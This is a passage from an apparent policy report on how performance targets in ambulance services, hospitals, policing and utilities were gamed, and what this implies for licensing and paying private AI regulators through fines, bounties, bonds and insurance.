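| 95% of life-threatening calls within 14 minutes (urban) or 19 (rural) | Key target | 19 | 25 |
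| 95% of other emergency calls within 14 or 19 minutes | Minor target, dropped in 2004 | 13 | 7 |
| 75% of other emergency calls within 8 minutes | None | 1 | 1 |

The third row may show output distortion. The number of services meeting that standard reached 18 in 2001–02 and then fell every year, while results on the main target improved.

The other countries did much worse on the main target. Scotland and Wales reached fewer than 60% of life-threatening calls in time, and Northern Ireland reached 51% in 2005–06. Wales had the same deadline as England, and its service spent more per head than rural English services. A Welsh audit found that using English definitions would have changed the number of life-threatening calls by only 0.6%. But the Welsh service had old vehicles and weak management, so star ratings may not explain the whole difference.

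English inspectors checked ambulance services' reported response times by plotting the number of calls at each time. The number should fall fairly smoothly as times get longer, but some services had a spike at eight minutes and a drop just after it. The inspectors used the calls that took between seven and eight minutes to predict how many should have taken between eight and nine, then compared this with the records. About a third of services had "corrected" some times by hand. These corrections improved a service's result by at most 6%, while some services had gained up to 20%, so most of the improvement in recorded times appears to have been real.

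These records did not show the drawbacks of faster responses. Some services allegedly moved ambulances from the countryside to towns, where they could reach more people within eight minutes. Some staff complained that reaching a patient in 8.01 minutes counted as a failure even if the patient was saved.

### Hospital waiting times

*Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) used Scotland as a comparison to study England's waiting-time targets for non-emergency treatment. From 2000 the English government announced a falling limit on waiting times and dismissed some managers whose hospitals missed it. Scotland had a limit but did not enforce it in this way. The study subtracted the change in Scottish waits from the change in English waits.

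By this measure, the English policy cut the average wait by 13 days and the wait at the 90th percentile, which one patient in ten exceeds, by 55 days. English hospitals also admitted 11% more non-emergency patients than they otherwise would have. Propper and colleagues found no drop in emergency admissions, no change in how long patients stayed and no sign of worse care, but found that some hospitals had manipulated their waiting lists by suspending or removing patients.

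The study's regression implies that only about 20 of the 55 days came from shorter waits in England, and that the other 35 came from longer waits in Scotland. The estimate is right only if, without the targets, English waits would have grown as Scottish waits did. Wales and Northern Ireland had similar trends to Scotland, which supports this assumption. A companion study, *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, found that England improved relative to Scotland whichever data it used, though the size of the effect varied.

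Researchers disagree more about another English target, that no patient should spend more than four hours in an emergency department. Bevan and Hood report that hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations during the weeks when officials measured waiting times. Some kept patients in ambulances outside until staff could see them within four hours. To meet a related rule that patients must have a bed within 12 hours of admission, one hospital put trolleys in hallways and called them beds. In official figures for 2004–05, hospitals dealt with 96% of patients within four hours, but only 77% of patients surveyed said they were dealt with in that time.

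Kelman and Friedman (2009), in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, used data from all 155 hospital trusts to test for effort substitution, which means doing less of the work that isn't measured, and for gaming of the waiting times. Waits improved greatly between 2003 and 2006, and the study found no evidence of either problem.

Both accounts could be right. Inspections and staff surveys can prove that a practice happened somewhere, while a study of every hospital shows whether it was common enough to change overall results. But a statistical study can find harm only in things that hospitals recorded. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019) found that the four-hour target shortened the waits it affected by 21 minutes and led doctors to treat patients more intensively and admit more of them. Although the target distorted medical decisions, deaths fell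 by 14%, apparently because of the shorter waits.

An authority could avoid gaming by attaching no consequences to its figures, but it would probably lose the improvements that consequences bring. Bevan and Hamblin describe an experiment in Wisconsin that compared 24 hospitals ranked in a widely publicised report with others that received their results privately or not at all. The publicly ranked hospitals made significantly greater efforts to improve. The Health Foundation's *On targets* recommends relying less on penalties and more on helping hospitals to improve, but Wales and Scotland had used gentler systems with poor results. Bevan and Hamblin conclude that any system strong enough to work will encourage gaming, so its designers should plan for gaming from the start.

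### When the overseer wants a good figure too

In the Soviet Union, officials who supervised factories depended on the same production figures as the factories did. Bevan and Hood describe how these officials tolerated or even encouraged gaming. They suspect a milder version of this in England, where ministers wanted to announce shorter waits and no government body systematically checked the hospitals' figures. When the Welsh ambulance service missed its 75% target, the Welsh government openly lowered the target to 65% and then to 60%, and the service missed those as well.

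The police in England and Wales are a closer parallel to a private regulator, because they decide which complaints count as crimes and are judged by the total. Between 2006–07 and 2011–12, recorded crime fell about twice as fast as crime measured by a large household survey that covered similar offences. In 2013 James Patrick, a London police constable, told a parliamentary committee that his force was understating serious crimes. The national statistics regulator withdrew its quality mark from the police figures in January 2014.

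Later that year the police inspectorate compared a large sample of calls and other reports from the public with the crimes that forces had recorded. It estimated that police failed to record 19% of the crimes reported to them, or more than 800,000 a year. The share was 26% for sexual offences and 33% for violence. Inspectors mostly blamed heavy workloads, weak supervision and poor knowledge of the rules, but in some forces they also found pressure to meet performance targets. Ministers had abolished national police targets in 2010, so much of that pressure came from the forces' own managers.

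An American banking regulator helped a bank misreport its capital. The Office of Thrift Supervision was funded by fees from the savings banks it oversaw, which could switch to a different regulator. In May 2008 one of its senior officials let IndyMac, a failing California lender, count $18 million it had just received as if the money had arrived by the end of March. This kept the bank's reported capital above the threshold for "well capitalised", so it avoided restrictions on taking certain deposits. IndyMac collapsed in July, and the Treasury's inspector general revealed the backdating in December.

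A private AI regulator would also depend on its clients' fees, and outcome-based licensing would give it a second reason to want their incident counts to look low. Suppose a client has 18 incidents in a year against a ceiling of 15, and downgrading four borderline incidents would bring the count to 14. If the authority judged only the client by the count, the regulator could refuse to downgrade them and risk only annoying the client. If the regulator's own licence depended on the count, refusing would put that at risk too. The client would supply the records and the regulator would grade them, and both would benefit from errors that lowered the count.

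Clark and Hadfield expect rival regulators to expose cheating, but a rival would seldom see another regulator's client records. The authority could instead hold clients to the ceiling and test regulators on the accuracy of their counts. A regulator that reported 18 incidents would pass if the authority's own check suggested 19, but one that reported 12 would fail if the check suggested 30, even though 12 is under the ceiling. If the authority also held regulators to the ceiling, it would need to punish a false count much more heavily than a missed target.

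### Countermeasures

Hospitals knew which weeks would be measured, so they could bring in extra staff for those weeks. If the authority had picked two weeks at random after the end of the year, extra staffing in any given week would have had only a 1 in 26 chance of helping. Bevan and Hood suggest publishing the rules of such a draw but not its result, much as drivers may know where speed cameras are but not which ones are switched on. They argue from theory and do not report a trial.

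Harold Shipman, an English doctor, murdered at least 215 patients. Statistical monitoring of deaths could have identified him as early as 1988. But he seemed able to stop when he was under suspicion, so if a limit on deaths had been published, he would probably have stayed below it.

For AI, the authority could wait until weeks have passed before choosing which ones to examine, provided that clients keep complete logs. This would work better for checking records than for measuring harm, because if a regulator's clients cause 100 harms a year, a two-week sample would contain about four on average, too few to judge the regulator by.

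**Separate data collection.** The household crime survey was useful because the police did not run it. The patient survey was useful for the same reason in emergency departments, although patients can misremember how long they waited. The strongest evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired and paid private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues found that the auditors reported 7% of plants as exceeding the legal limit for airborne particles, when the true figure was 59%.

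For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a common fund and had a second team repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants then polluted less. The researchers made these changes together, so the experiment does not show how much each contributed. The auditors could also measure pollution directly at the chimney, whereas a second team checking an AI developer would usually need the developer's records.

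Adding indicators does not by itself prevent gaming. In a model by Holmström and Milgrom, cited by Bevan and Hood, neither a few good indicators nor many poor ones prevent distortion. Hospital star ratings used about 50 measures, yet a study found no relationship between a hospital's stars and the quality of its adult intensive care.

Using several indicators is more helpful when gaming one would make it disagree with the others. Bevan and Hamblin propose recording how often ambulance crews restart a patient's heart, because faster response times deserve investigation if this figure stays flat. An AI authority could compare a regulator's count of break-ins by its clients' AI agents with complaints from the affected organisations. If the count halved but complaints did not, an auditor should find out why.

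**Delayed payment.** The star ratings did not hold back rewards until the figures had proved reliable, so the British studies offer no direct evidence on whether delay reduces cheating. Suppose a private regulator would earn a $2 million bonus by falsifying its figures, and the chance of discovery is 10% within one year and 40% within five. If discovery cancels the bonus, cheating is worth $1.8 million on average when the authority pays after one year and $1.2 million when it pays after five. Delay reduces the temptation only if somebody keeps checking the figures, and it does not remove it, because an undetected cheat still gets paid. Combining the five-year delay with a $3 million fine for discovery in that period would reduce the average gain to zero.

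**Whistleblowing.** In 2006 whistleblowers at one English ambulance service contacted the health service's fraud investigators, and an audit then found that six of 31 services had recorded response times inaccurately. Nursing home inspectors in the United States and Australia rarely finish a visit without a useful tip from staff. But tips are haphazard, and an employee of a private regulator may hesitate to expose a false figure that keeps the firm in business. The regulator's staff and its clients' staff should both have legal protection and a confidential way to report to the authority.

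Auditors made spot checks at 41 English hospital trusts in 2002 and found errors in at least one indicator at 19 trusts and deliberate misreporting at three. An earlier investigation had found that nine trusts had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Outside pressure exposed five of those cases, and the trusts identified the other four themselves.

Auditors have to check repeatedly. Inspectors named Wiltshire's ambulance service as one of the worst offenders in 2003, but its control room staff changed the times of nearly 600 life-threatening calls between April 2005 and July 2006. Police forces improved under repeated inspection. The inspectorate estimated that they recorded about 81% of reported crimes in 2014 and about 92% by the early 2020s. Better recording raises the number of recorded crimes, so that count would have made the improvement look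 like a rise in crime.

An AI authority could also borrow the inspectors' test for spikes. Suppose a regulator grades incidents from 0 to 100, and only those graded 50 or above count towards its target. It has 90 incidents graded 45 to 49 but 30 graded 50 to 54. Even if 55% of these incidents would normally fall in the lower group, chance would produce a split this uneven less than once in 100,000 times. The authority would still have to read the files before accusing anyone. One ambulance service had a spike at every whole minute because staff rounded the times they typed in.

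## Paying and penalising regulators by results

Attaching money to a target strengthens both the effort to meet it and the temptation to falsify the figures. Governments have tied money to targets for decades in electricity and water supply, where customers usually have only one possible supplier.

### How utility regulators pay for quality

Under rate-of-return regulation, officials set prices that cover a utility's costs and give it a fair return on its investment, so the utility has little reason to save money. Knowledge Problem's *Regulation and Utility Performance* points out that the utility may also spend on the wrong things, because it earns a profit on new equipment but not on trimming the trees that can bring down power lines. Under a price cap, officials fix the highest price the utility may charge for several years and let it keep some or all of what it saves. The utility can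 save by working more efficiently, but also by cutting repair crews so far that outages last longer.

Officials therefore often add a payment for quality:

payment = rate × (target − actual)

Suppose an electricity company's target is that customers lose an average of 40 minutes of power a year, and the rate is £1 million a minute. The company pays £6 million if customers lose 46 minutes and earns £6 million if they lose 34. Many schemes limit the effect of luck. With a dead band of two minutes either side of the target, the company would neither pay nor earn anything for results between 38 and 42 minutes, and both sums would fall to £4 million. A cap of £10 million would limit its losses in a year of severe storms.

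The payment or penalty rate can be based on how much harm customers think a failure does them. Ofwat, the water regulator for England and Wales, surveyed customers about the effect of particular failures, described in everyday terms (*PR24*, 2023). The alternative is to decide how much money a company should have at stake and divide it by the likely range of results. If £20 million is at stake over a range of ten minutes, the rate is £2 million a minute.

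The British energy regulator, Ofgem, applies a scheme of this kind to 14 regional electricity networks owned by six groups. It measures how often customers lose power and for how long. The table shows the first two years of the current price control, from April 2023 to March 2025, using figures from Ofgem's *Annual report* (2026).

| Network group | Payment for power cuts | As a share of the maximum reward | Payment under all seven financial incentives |
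|---|---|---|---|
| SP Energy Networks | +£4.9m | 9% | +£17.7m |
| SP Electricity North West | +£1.3m | 5% | +£11.6m |
| UK Power Networks | −£6.3m | −8% | +£43.7m |
| National Grid | −£14.0m | −13% | +£13.8m |
| Scottish and Southern | −£18.0m | −33% | −£12.3m |
| Northern Powergrid | −£18.7m | −40% | −£17.1m |

Together the groups lost £50.9 million over power cuts. They lost £29.7 million of this in the first year, according to Ofgem's *RIIO-2 Electricity Distribution Annual Report 2023 to 2024* (2025). Most networks had fewer or shorter cuts in the second year, but many still missed targets that Ofgem had deliberately made difficult.

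National Grid's networks lost £14.0 million over power cuts but still gained £13.8 million overall, mainly because they earned £20.9 million for how they were run. A private AI regulator could similarly offset a bad record on one harm with good results on others. An authority could prevent this by cancelling all bonuses whenever the result for a serious harm falls below a minimum.

Ofgem believes its penalties change behaviour. It cites a network in southern England that scored 7.14 for its service to large new connections, against a target of 7.41, and paid a £0.74 million penalty. The next year the network scored 7.92. But networks often improve after an unusually bad year even without a penalty. The average score across all networks also rose, from 8.52 to 8.72, although no other network had paid a penalty.

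Anna Ter-Martirosyan and John Kwoka studied 78 large American electricity companies from 1993 to 1999. Incentive regulation, such as price caps, was associated with significantly longer power cuts, though not clearly with more frequent ones. Power cuts were not longer where officials combined it with quality standards. States chose their own rules, so other differences between them may explain part of this result. The study still suggests that an authority that rewards private regulators for low cost also needs a quality standard.

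Many governments have adopted incentives without clear goals. The MIT economist Paul Joskow found in a 2024 review that most American states now use some form of incentive regulation for electricity distribution, but that administrative convenience drove many of the early experiments.

### The Southern California Edison case

California ran a scheme that paid the electricity company Southern California Edison for satisfied customers and few injuries. *Decision Regarding Performance Based Ratemaking (PBR), Finding Violations of PBR Standards* (2008), the ruling on the case by the state utility commission (CPUC), sets out the formula. From 1997, the target was for 64% of surveyed customers to give one of the top two scores. Results within three percentage points of the target brought no reward or penalty. Each point beyond that was worth $2 million, up to $10 million a year, so a score of 70%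 earned $6 million. If the share fell below 56% in any one of four areas, such as telephone service, Edison could earn no reward.

An independent company ran the surveys, but Edison supplied the telephone numbers. Some of its planners, who design new connections, entered wrong numbers for customers who might complain, or gave the number of a friendly contact. Meter readers used a button, pressed after a conversation, to choose which of their own customers could be surveyed. An outside measurer is of little use if the company being measured chooses the sample. Private AI regulators could similarly choose which clients' records an examiner reads.

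In March 2003 an Edison executive received an anonymous letter about the manipulation. The company's auditors concluded that any problems were inadvertent. A second letter in November led to an outside investigation. Edison informed the commission the following March, by which time the scheme had run for seven years.

The injury figures were also wrong, mostly because Edison had not recorded injuries that needed only first aid. The Los Angeles Times (2004) reported that Edison's general counsel denied any fraud in the safety data. But some managers had asked injured employees to take holiday instead of sick leave, according to EHS Today's *California Utility Admits Lying about Safety Data to Win Bonuses*. The commission later recalculated the injury target from Edison's most recent seven years of data, which lowered it from 13.0 injuries per 200,000 hours worked to 9.8 and then to 8.6. Each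 unrecorded injury would therefore have made the next target harder to meet honestly.

In 2008 the commission ordered Edison to return or give up $83 million in rewards, refund $32.7 million that customers had paid towards employee bonuses, and pay a $30 million fine. Edison argued that it had found too few falsified surveys to change the results, but the commission took back every satisfaction reward because it could not trust the data.

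The fine was probably too small to deter another company. If honest figures would have earned Edison nothing, cheating to gain $83 million at the risk of a $30 million fine would have been profitable on average unless the chance of discovery was above about 73%. A fine of $102 million, the most that Commission staff had suggested, would have lowered that threshold to 45%.

### Paying a private AI regulator

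An authority could apply the utility formula to private regulators A and B from the reporting example. After correction for unreported harm, A's clients cause 20 harms per million uses and B's cause 40, against a target of 30. Each regulator's clients have 12 million uses a year, so if the government values preventing one harm at $10,000, a difference of one harm per million uses is worth $120,000 a year. With a dead band that excludes the first two harms per million on either side of the target, A earns $960,000 and B pays $960,000.

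If the authority used the uncorrected reports (16 per million for A and 12 for B) with a target of 15, B would earn $120,000 and A nothing. Unlike under a pass mark, B's payment would also grow with each further harm it missed.

Customers pay for utilities' performance rewards through their bills. If each AI developer paid its own regulator's bonus, the two could agree on generous gradings and share the benefit in other ways. The authority could instead charge all developers a levy and pay regulators from a common fund, as in an experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat. Penalties would go back into the fund.

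A bonus for low harm differs from the fees SB 813 forbids, which depend on what an IVO finds, although the two may look alike. A regulator that earns a fee for a favourable audit controls the result that gets it paid, and it loses money by reporting a dangerous flaw. With a bonus for low harm, the regulator gains by reporting the flaw if the client then repairs it, provided that somebody other than the regulator measures the harm.

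### Rewarding regulators for the violations they find

An authority could instead pay a regulator for each violation it finds, which Bova and colleagues call a bounty. In their model, a developer that skips precautions brings its system to market faster but risks a disaster. If skipping them makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the formulas imply that developers as a group do better with precautions once the risk of disaster from skipping them exceeds about 33%. But competition discourages them from taking precautions on their own until the risk reaches about 78%. A private regulator can do the most good when the risk is between these two figures.

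Regulators here receive a bounty of two units for each violation they catch. A thorough regulator spends one unit for a 60% chance of catching a violation, so it earns 0.2 units on average while its clients are reckless. Once clients notice its tools and become careful, it catches nothing and loses the unit it spent, while a careless regulator loses nothing. Regulators then stop investing, and their clients go back to skipping precautions.

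Bova and colleagues simulated a bounty of 1.2 units with 50 regulators and 50 developers that tend to copy their more successful peers. Regulators learned not to invest, and developers stayed reckless in the range where precautions mattered most. Paying every regulator instead, and taking the money back for violations it missed, made thorough regulators much more common. Some still became complacent once their clients were behaving well.

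In the model, this market does better than a government that does all the inspecting. The government inspector reduced risk more but slowed developers when the risk was too low to justify the delay. Private regulators stopped investing where they could not change their clients' behaviour, which Bova and colleagues count as protection against excessive regulation. For catastrophic risks this is a weakness, because regulators would give up on the clients that are hardest to control. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that over-regulation matters little when harm to outsiders is large enough, and that larger payments are then justified.

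The model also leaves out collusion between regulators and clients. It assumes that clients can tell how thorough a regulator is, but a regulator could advertise expensive tools and rarely use them.

Bova and colleagues warn that a reputation for catching violations can act as a hidden bounty if it helps a regulator win business. That reward would shrink as clients became more careful and left fewer violations to catch. Planted faults would avoid this problem because examiners can keep supplying them, so an authority could safely pay a regulator for each one it finds.

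### Results pay and unmeasured work

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained why paying for results leads to output distortion, the neglect of whatever a target leaves out. Workers with several tasks divide their time according to what each task earns, so paying only for the measurable tasks draws time away from the rest.

Suppose a private regulator has 20 analysts. Each analyst working on chatbot safety prevents $300,000 of measurable harm a year. Each one working on safeguards against biological weapons prevents an average of $500,000 a year, but nobody can observe it. If it is paid a flat fee, the regulator follows its professional judgment and assigns ten analysts to each.

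| | Flat fee | Bonus of 10% of measured harm prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts on chatbots | 10 | 20 |
| Analysts on biological weapons | 10 | 0 |
| Measured harm prevented | $3 million | $6 million |
| All harm prevented | $8 million | $6 million |

The figures the authority sees are twice as high, even though the public is worse off. The bonus might also lead the regulator to hire more staff, but the regulator would need 27 analysts working on chatbots to prevent as much harm as before.

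Holmström and Milgrom concluded that a flat wage can be best, even for a task that an employer can measure well, when another important task cannot be measured and competes for the worker's time. Flat pay relies on the worker doing some of the unmeasured work anyway, which a regulator under pressure to cut costs might not do.

They also propose giving measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people. An authority could license some regulators for everyday harms and pay them partly by results. It could license others for catastrophic risks, pay them a fixed fee and examine their work closely. Developers would deal with two regulators, but neither regulator could earn a larger bonus by neglecting catastrophic risk.

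### Why a fine cannot deter laxity about catastrophes

Large fines might seem to solve the problem, since an authority can observe a catastrophe when it happens. Suppose that being lax saves a regulator $2 million a year and adds 0.001 to the annual chance of a catastrophe. A fine deters the regulator only if

added chance of catastrophe × fine > yearly saving

so the fine has to exceed $2 million ÷ 0.001, or $2 billion. If investigators would blame the regulator only half the time, it has to exceed $4 billion.

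Few private regulators could pay such a fine. A regulator with $50 million in assets can lose no more than that, so its expected loss from being lax is $50,000 a year, a fortieth of what it saves by being lax. Economists call such a firm judgment-proof. Non-profit regulators may be even harder to deter with fines. Joskow notes a similar difficulty with the non-profit organisations that run parts of the American electricity grid, which have "no equity to put at risk".

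A fine of this size, imposed regardless of fault, would also fall on careful regulators. A careful regulator whose clients still had a 0.001 chance of a catastrophe each year would lose an average of $2 million a year. It would have to charge clients more or leave the market. Limiting the fine to regulators at fault would protect careful ones, but only if investigators could recognise fault after a disaster.

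A fine for laxity itself can be much smaller, because examiners are more likely to catch laxity than a catastrophe is to happen. If they have a 20% chance of discovering laxity each year, a fine above $10 million is enough to deter it.

### Bonds, deferred pay and immunity

An authority can protect itself against a regulator's insolvency by requiring a bond in advance that the regulator forfeits if it fails. But if tying up money costs 3% a year, a $2 billion bond would cost $60 million a year to deter laxity that saves the regulator $2 million. A $10 million bond that the regulator forfeits if examiners discover laxity would cost $300,000 a year.

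The authority could also hold back part of each year's fees. If it kept $3 million a year for ten years, the regulator would have $30 million at stake. That could deter laxity about harms that take several years to appear, such as dependence on a chatbot. But it would add only $30,000 a year to the regulator's expected loss from a catastrophe, given the 0.001 chance of one.

Catastrophe bonds draw on investors' money instead. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes that developers issue them and suggests that governments could make them a condition of a licence. Investors put their money into a separate legal entity that holds it as collateral, and the developer pays them regular interest. If a defined catastrophe happens, the investors lose some or all of their money. This solves the insolvency problem because the money is already set aside. The bonds would penalise a lax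 regulator only if investors noticed its laxity and demanded more interest from its clients, who might then change regulators.

The FRONTIER Act would protect licensed IVOs from most lawsuits over catastrophes. This would remove little deterrence for a small firm, which could not pay such claims anyway. But without immunity an IVO would probably have to buy insurance, and an insurer with its own money at risk would have a reason to check the IVO's work.

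### Mandatory insurance

Some critics of client-paid verifiers would rely on insurers more directly. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes that the law require developers to carry liability insurance, because a lenient insurer would lose its own money.

Insurance can also spread the cost of a rare disaster over many years. If a developer must carry $2 billion of cover, lax safeguards that raise the annual chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points should add $2 million a year to a fair premium. A small company can pay that, but not a $2 billion fine.

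Advocates point to fire insurance. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, describes how Benjamin Franklin's fire insurance company, founded in Philadelphia in 1752, spread methods of preventing fires and encouraged builders to use brick. Dattani and Kvist co-founded a company in the AI insurance business, so they have a commercial interest in the idea. A blog post by LawAI, a think tank on law and AI, explains why an insurer may care more about safety than its customers do. A fire-resistant house also protects the houses around it, so an insurer covering the whole street gains more from it than the owner does. An insurer of several AI developers might similarly gain by spreading one developer's safety method to the others.

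Critics doubt that insurers can measure the risk. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says that insurers cannot see which models a customer runs, how it governs them, or whether it has the safety controls it claims. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and insurers still did not develop a way to verify customers' security. Another LawAI post attributes part of the problem to missing data, because most victims of cyberattacks did not have to report them and chose not to. Insurers began by covering data breaches, which state laws required companies to report. Mandatory AI incident reports could help in the same way, but they would include few or no catastrophes.

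AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have already asked officials for permission to limit their cover for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. If no insurer sold this cover, requiring it would amount to a ban.

Insurers also care only about losses they would have to pay. Under current American law, developers are liable only if they skip well-established precautions that victims can prove would have prevented the harm, as Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* explains. An insurer would therefore gain little by demanding better precautions. Even with stricter liability, it would gain nothing from preventing losses above the limit of its cover. If a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, reducing its annual probability by 0.1 percentage points is worth $1 billion a year to society, but only $2 million a year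 to an insurer that provides $2 billion of cover.

A government could insure larger losses. Trout (2024) proposes a public programme that would be compulsory for developers that train models using more than a set amount of computing power. Developers would pay a fee for each training run, based on its estimated risk. He recommends calculating the fee from effective compute, which adjusts the amount of computing for improvements in efficiency. If the fee depended on compute alone, two developers using the same amount would pay the same, whatever their safeguards. To reward the clients of a good private regulator, the government would have to offer a discount for better safeguards, and it would need to know which safeguards work.

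## Whether licensing falls back on process when outcomes cannot be measured

A government can reward good safeguards only if it knows which ones work, and for catastrophic risks it cannot learn that from results. Likewise, if a licensing authority cannot tell from harm rates whether a private regulator is doing its job, it will judge what it can observe instead. Outcome-based licensing could then become accreditation, in which an official body certifies that an organisation is competent to assess others, regardless of the results.

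### The argument in steps

1. An authority that cannot observe results has to grant and renew licences on evidence about a regulator's methods, staff and documents.
2. The licence then certifies that the methods, staff and documents are acceptable, and carries no information about harm.
3. Regulators can compete by cutting any work that the authority does not examine.
4. The regime becomes accreditation, even if the law still describes it as outcome-based.

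Suppose a thorough check of a frontier model costs $5 million. Of this, $2 million pays for qualified staff, written methods and records, all of which the authority examines. The other $3 million pays for long, open-ended attempts to break the model's safeguards, which leave few written records. A regulator that cuts spending on these attempts to $500,000 still qualifies and can charge half as much. Hadfield and Clark's claim that the licence fixes quality would hold only for the $2 million of work that the authority examines.

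Licensing can also fall back on process for political reasons, even when outcomes are measurable. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that after a high-profile accident, legislators may stop setting target outcomes and start dictating the details of regulation. Private regulators would then have less room to find better methods, and their clients would have less reason to cooperate with them.

The American texts of 2026 already lean towards process. SB 813's criteria concern the organisation, and five of the FRONTIER Act's six grounds for revocation concern an IVO's conduct or methods. Accreditation does little harm if certificates have little effect, but some legislators want certificates to carry weight in court. Hadfield and Freedman report that a bill introduced in Ohio would give developers that submit to verification a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care. A victim would then have to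 rebut that presumption even if the certificate rested only on good paperwork.

### Why organisations measure what they can

In *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms*, Ouchi (1979) explained that organisations control people by their results or by their conduct, depending on whether managers can measure the results and whether they know which conduct produces them.

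| | Managers know which conduct works | Managers do not know which conduct works |
|---|---|---|
| Results are easy to measure | Control either (Apollo moon programme) | Control results (fashion boutique) |
| Results are hard to measure | Control conduct (tin can factory) | Control neither (research laboratory) |

In the tin can factory, a supervisor who sees every worker and machine follow the right steps knows that proper cans are coming out. Nobody can write rules that make a boutique's buyer successful, but the owner can measure sales and markdowns. A research laboratory cannot write rules that produce discoveries, and it cannot measure its results either, because a discovery may take decades to prove its worth. It therefore recruits carefully and relies on professional training and rituals such as seminars and journal articles.

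Protecting a model's weights from theft resembles the tin can factory. A theft might go unnoticed for months, but security specialists know many practices that make theft harder, and an authority can check for them. Stopping a model from helping with biological weapons is closer to the research laboratory, because nobody has a record showing which safeguards stop a determined attacker. An authority that inspects methods there is checking steps that may not work. The fallback argument therefore understates the problem for some catastrophic risks, because it assumes that a sound process exists.

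Even if an authority could attribute every AI catastrophe to the responsible regulator, it would still want to inspect the regulator's work beforehand. The Apollo programme had a clear measure of results, since a crew either came back or did not, but hundreds of ground controllers still monitored every step because a single failure would have been so disastrous.

Ouchi also studied a company whose purchasing department had 22 employees and bought about 100,000 items a year from 3,000 manufacturers. The warehouse that stored and shipped the goods needed about 1,400 employees, including some 150 managers. Purchasers could let competing bids settle the price, while warehouse foremen had to watch people work. Hadfield and Clark expect a saving from overseeing regulators instead of companies, but that saving depends on judging regulators by results. An authority that has to inspect the regulators'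 work will need more staff, as the warehouse did.

Ouchi concluded that people can work together if either their performance can be measured precisely or they share the same goals. A profit-seeking regulator paid by its clients to prevent rare catastrophes meets neither condition. An authority could improve measurement, for example by planting faults for regulators to find, or reduce the conflict of goals by paying regulators from a common fund. Licensing mission-driven non-profits might also help, though shared values are hard to maintain as staff come and go and rivals cut prices.

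The political scientist James Q. Wilson found the same pressures in government. His 1989 book *Bureaucracy* describes procedural organisations, whose managers can see what their staff do but not what that work achieves. In a peacetime army, for example, commanders can watch soldiers train but cannot know how they would fight. Managers in such organisations come to care most about whether staff follow the rules. An authority that oversees catastrophic AI risk would be in much the same position as the army's commanders.

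Wilson (1993), in *The Problem of Defining Agency Success*, described this problem in policing. A city's murder rate can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to policing, so people look for substitutes such as response times and arrest rates. He wrote that these "almost always turn out to be process measures" and may have no connection to the level of crime. Private organisations can at least be judged by their success in the market, but that does not help with private regulators, whose survival depends on satisfying developers.

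Wilson recommended measuring effects on a small scale. Police could choose a neighbourhood with a specific problem, such as a bar with frequent fights, and compare conditions before and after they intervened. They could track calls for help from nearby addresses, pay a resident to make regular counts, or survey households at random. An AI authority could pick a companion chatbot that tells some users to stop taking their medication and have outsiders measure how often this happens before and after the regulator orders a correction. This would provide evidence of what the regulator achieved without having to explain a national trend. But the method only works for faults that occur often enough to measure, and the authority would have to choose the faults, or regulators would pick easy ones.

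Michael Power's *The Audit Society* describes how checking spread from company accounts to medicine, teaching and the environment as governments demanded more accountability. According to LSE, where Power is a professor of accounting, he found that organisations were adopting numerical measures of performance to make themselves auditable. A later paper, *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, argues that auditing keeps growing despite heavy criticism because producing an audit trail also shapes how people in an organisation are disposed to act.

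A private AI regulator might respond in the same way. One tester who finds a serious weakness in ten minutes produces less documentation than a team that runs 10,000 routine attacks and finds nothing. If its licence depended on documentation, the regulator would have reason to hire the team. Power's argument applies less well to tests with known answers, because a regulator cannot find a planted fault by writing better documents.

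### Three approved processes that ended badly

On 25 July 2011 a private auditor gave Jensen Farms, a Colorado melon grower, a score of 96% and a rating of "superior" in an audit the farm had paid for. Six days later the first victim of a listeria outbreak fell ill. The farm's cantaloupes infected at least 147 people, of whom 33 died.

Federal investigators who visited in September found water pooling on the floor of the packing shed, equipment that was hard to clean, and no step to cool the melons before cold storage. Thirteen of their 39 swabs tested positive for listeria. Congressional investigators reported in January 2012 that the auditors had not held the farm to federal safety guidance for melons, because the guidance was voluntary.

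The result in this case could have been measured. Swabs would have revealed far more than the checklist did, at little cost. The authority in a similar AI scheme should ask whether it can test for the hazard directly before it relies on documents.

Credit rating agencies assess how likely borrowers are to repay. Between 2000 and 2007, Moody's gave its highest rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities, according to the January 2011 report of the official inquiry into the financial crisis. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given that rating in 2006. A 2006 law had required agencies to register and disclose their methods, but it barred the US securities regulator from controlling the methods or the ratings.

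Unlike an AI catastrophe, a default is easy to observe, so the government could have compared the credit rating agencies' ratings with results. But defaults stayed low while house prices rose, and when prices fell, large numbers of securities failed together. The agencies would probably have met an outcome target until prices fell. A regulator of frontier AI might similarly have a clean record on many models that shared one undiscovered weakness.

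Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after software that relied on a single sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing employees had done much of the certification work for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software before the agency left it out of its pilot training requirements.

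A House committee reported in September 2020 that both Boeing and the FAA considered the 737 MAX compliant with the rules. The committee took two crashes of a compliant aircraft as proof that the regulatory system was flawed. Measuring results would not have been enough either. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if nobody corrected the fault, but it let the aircraft keep flying.

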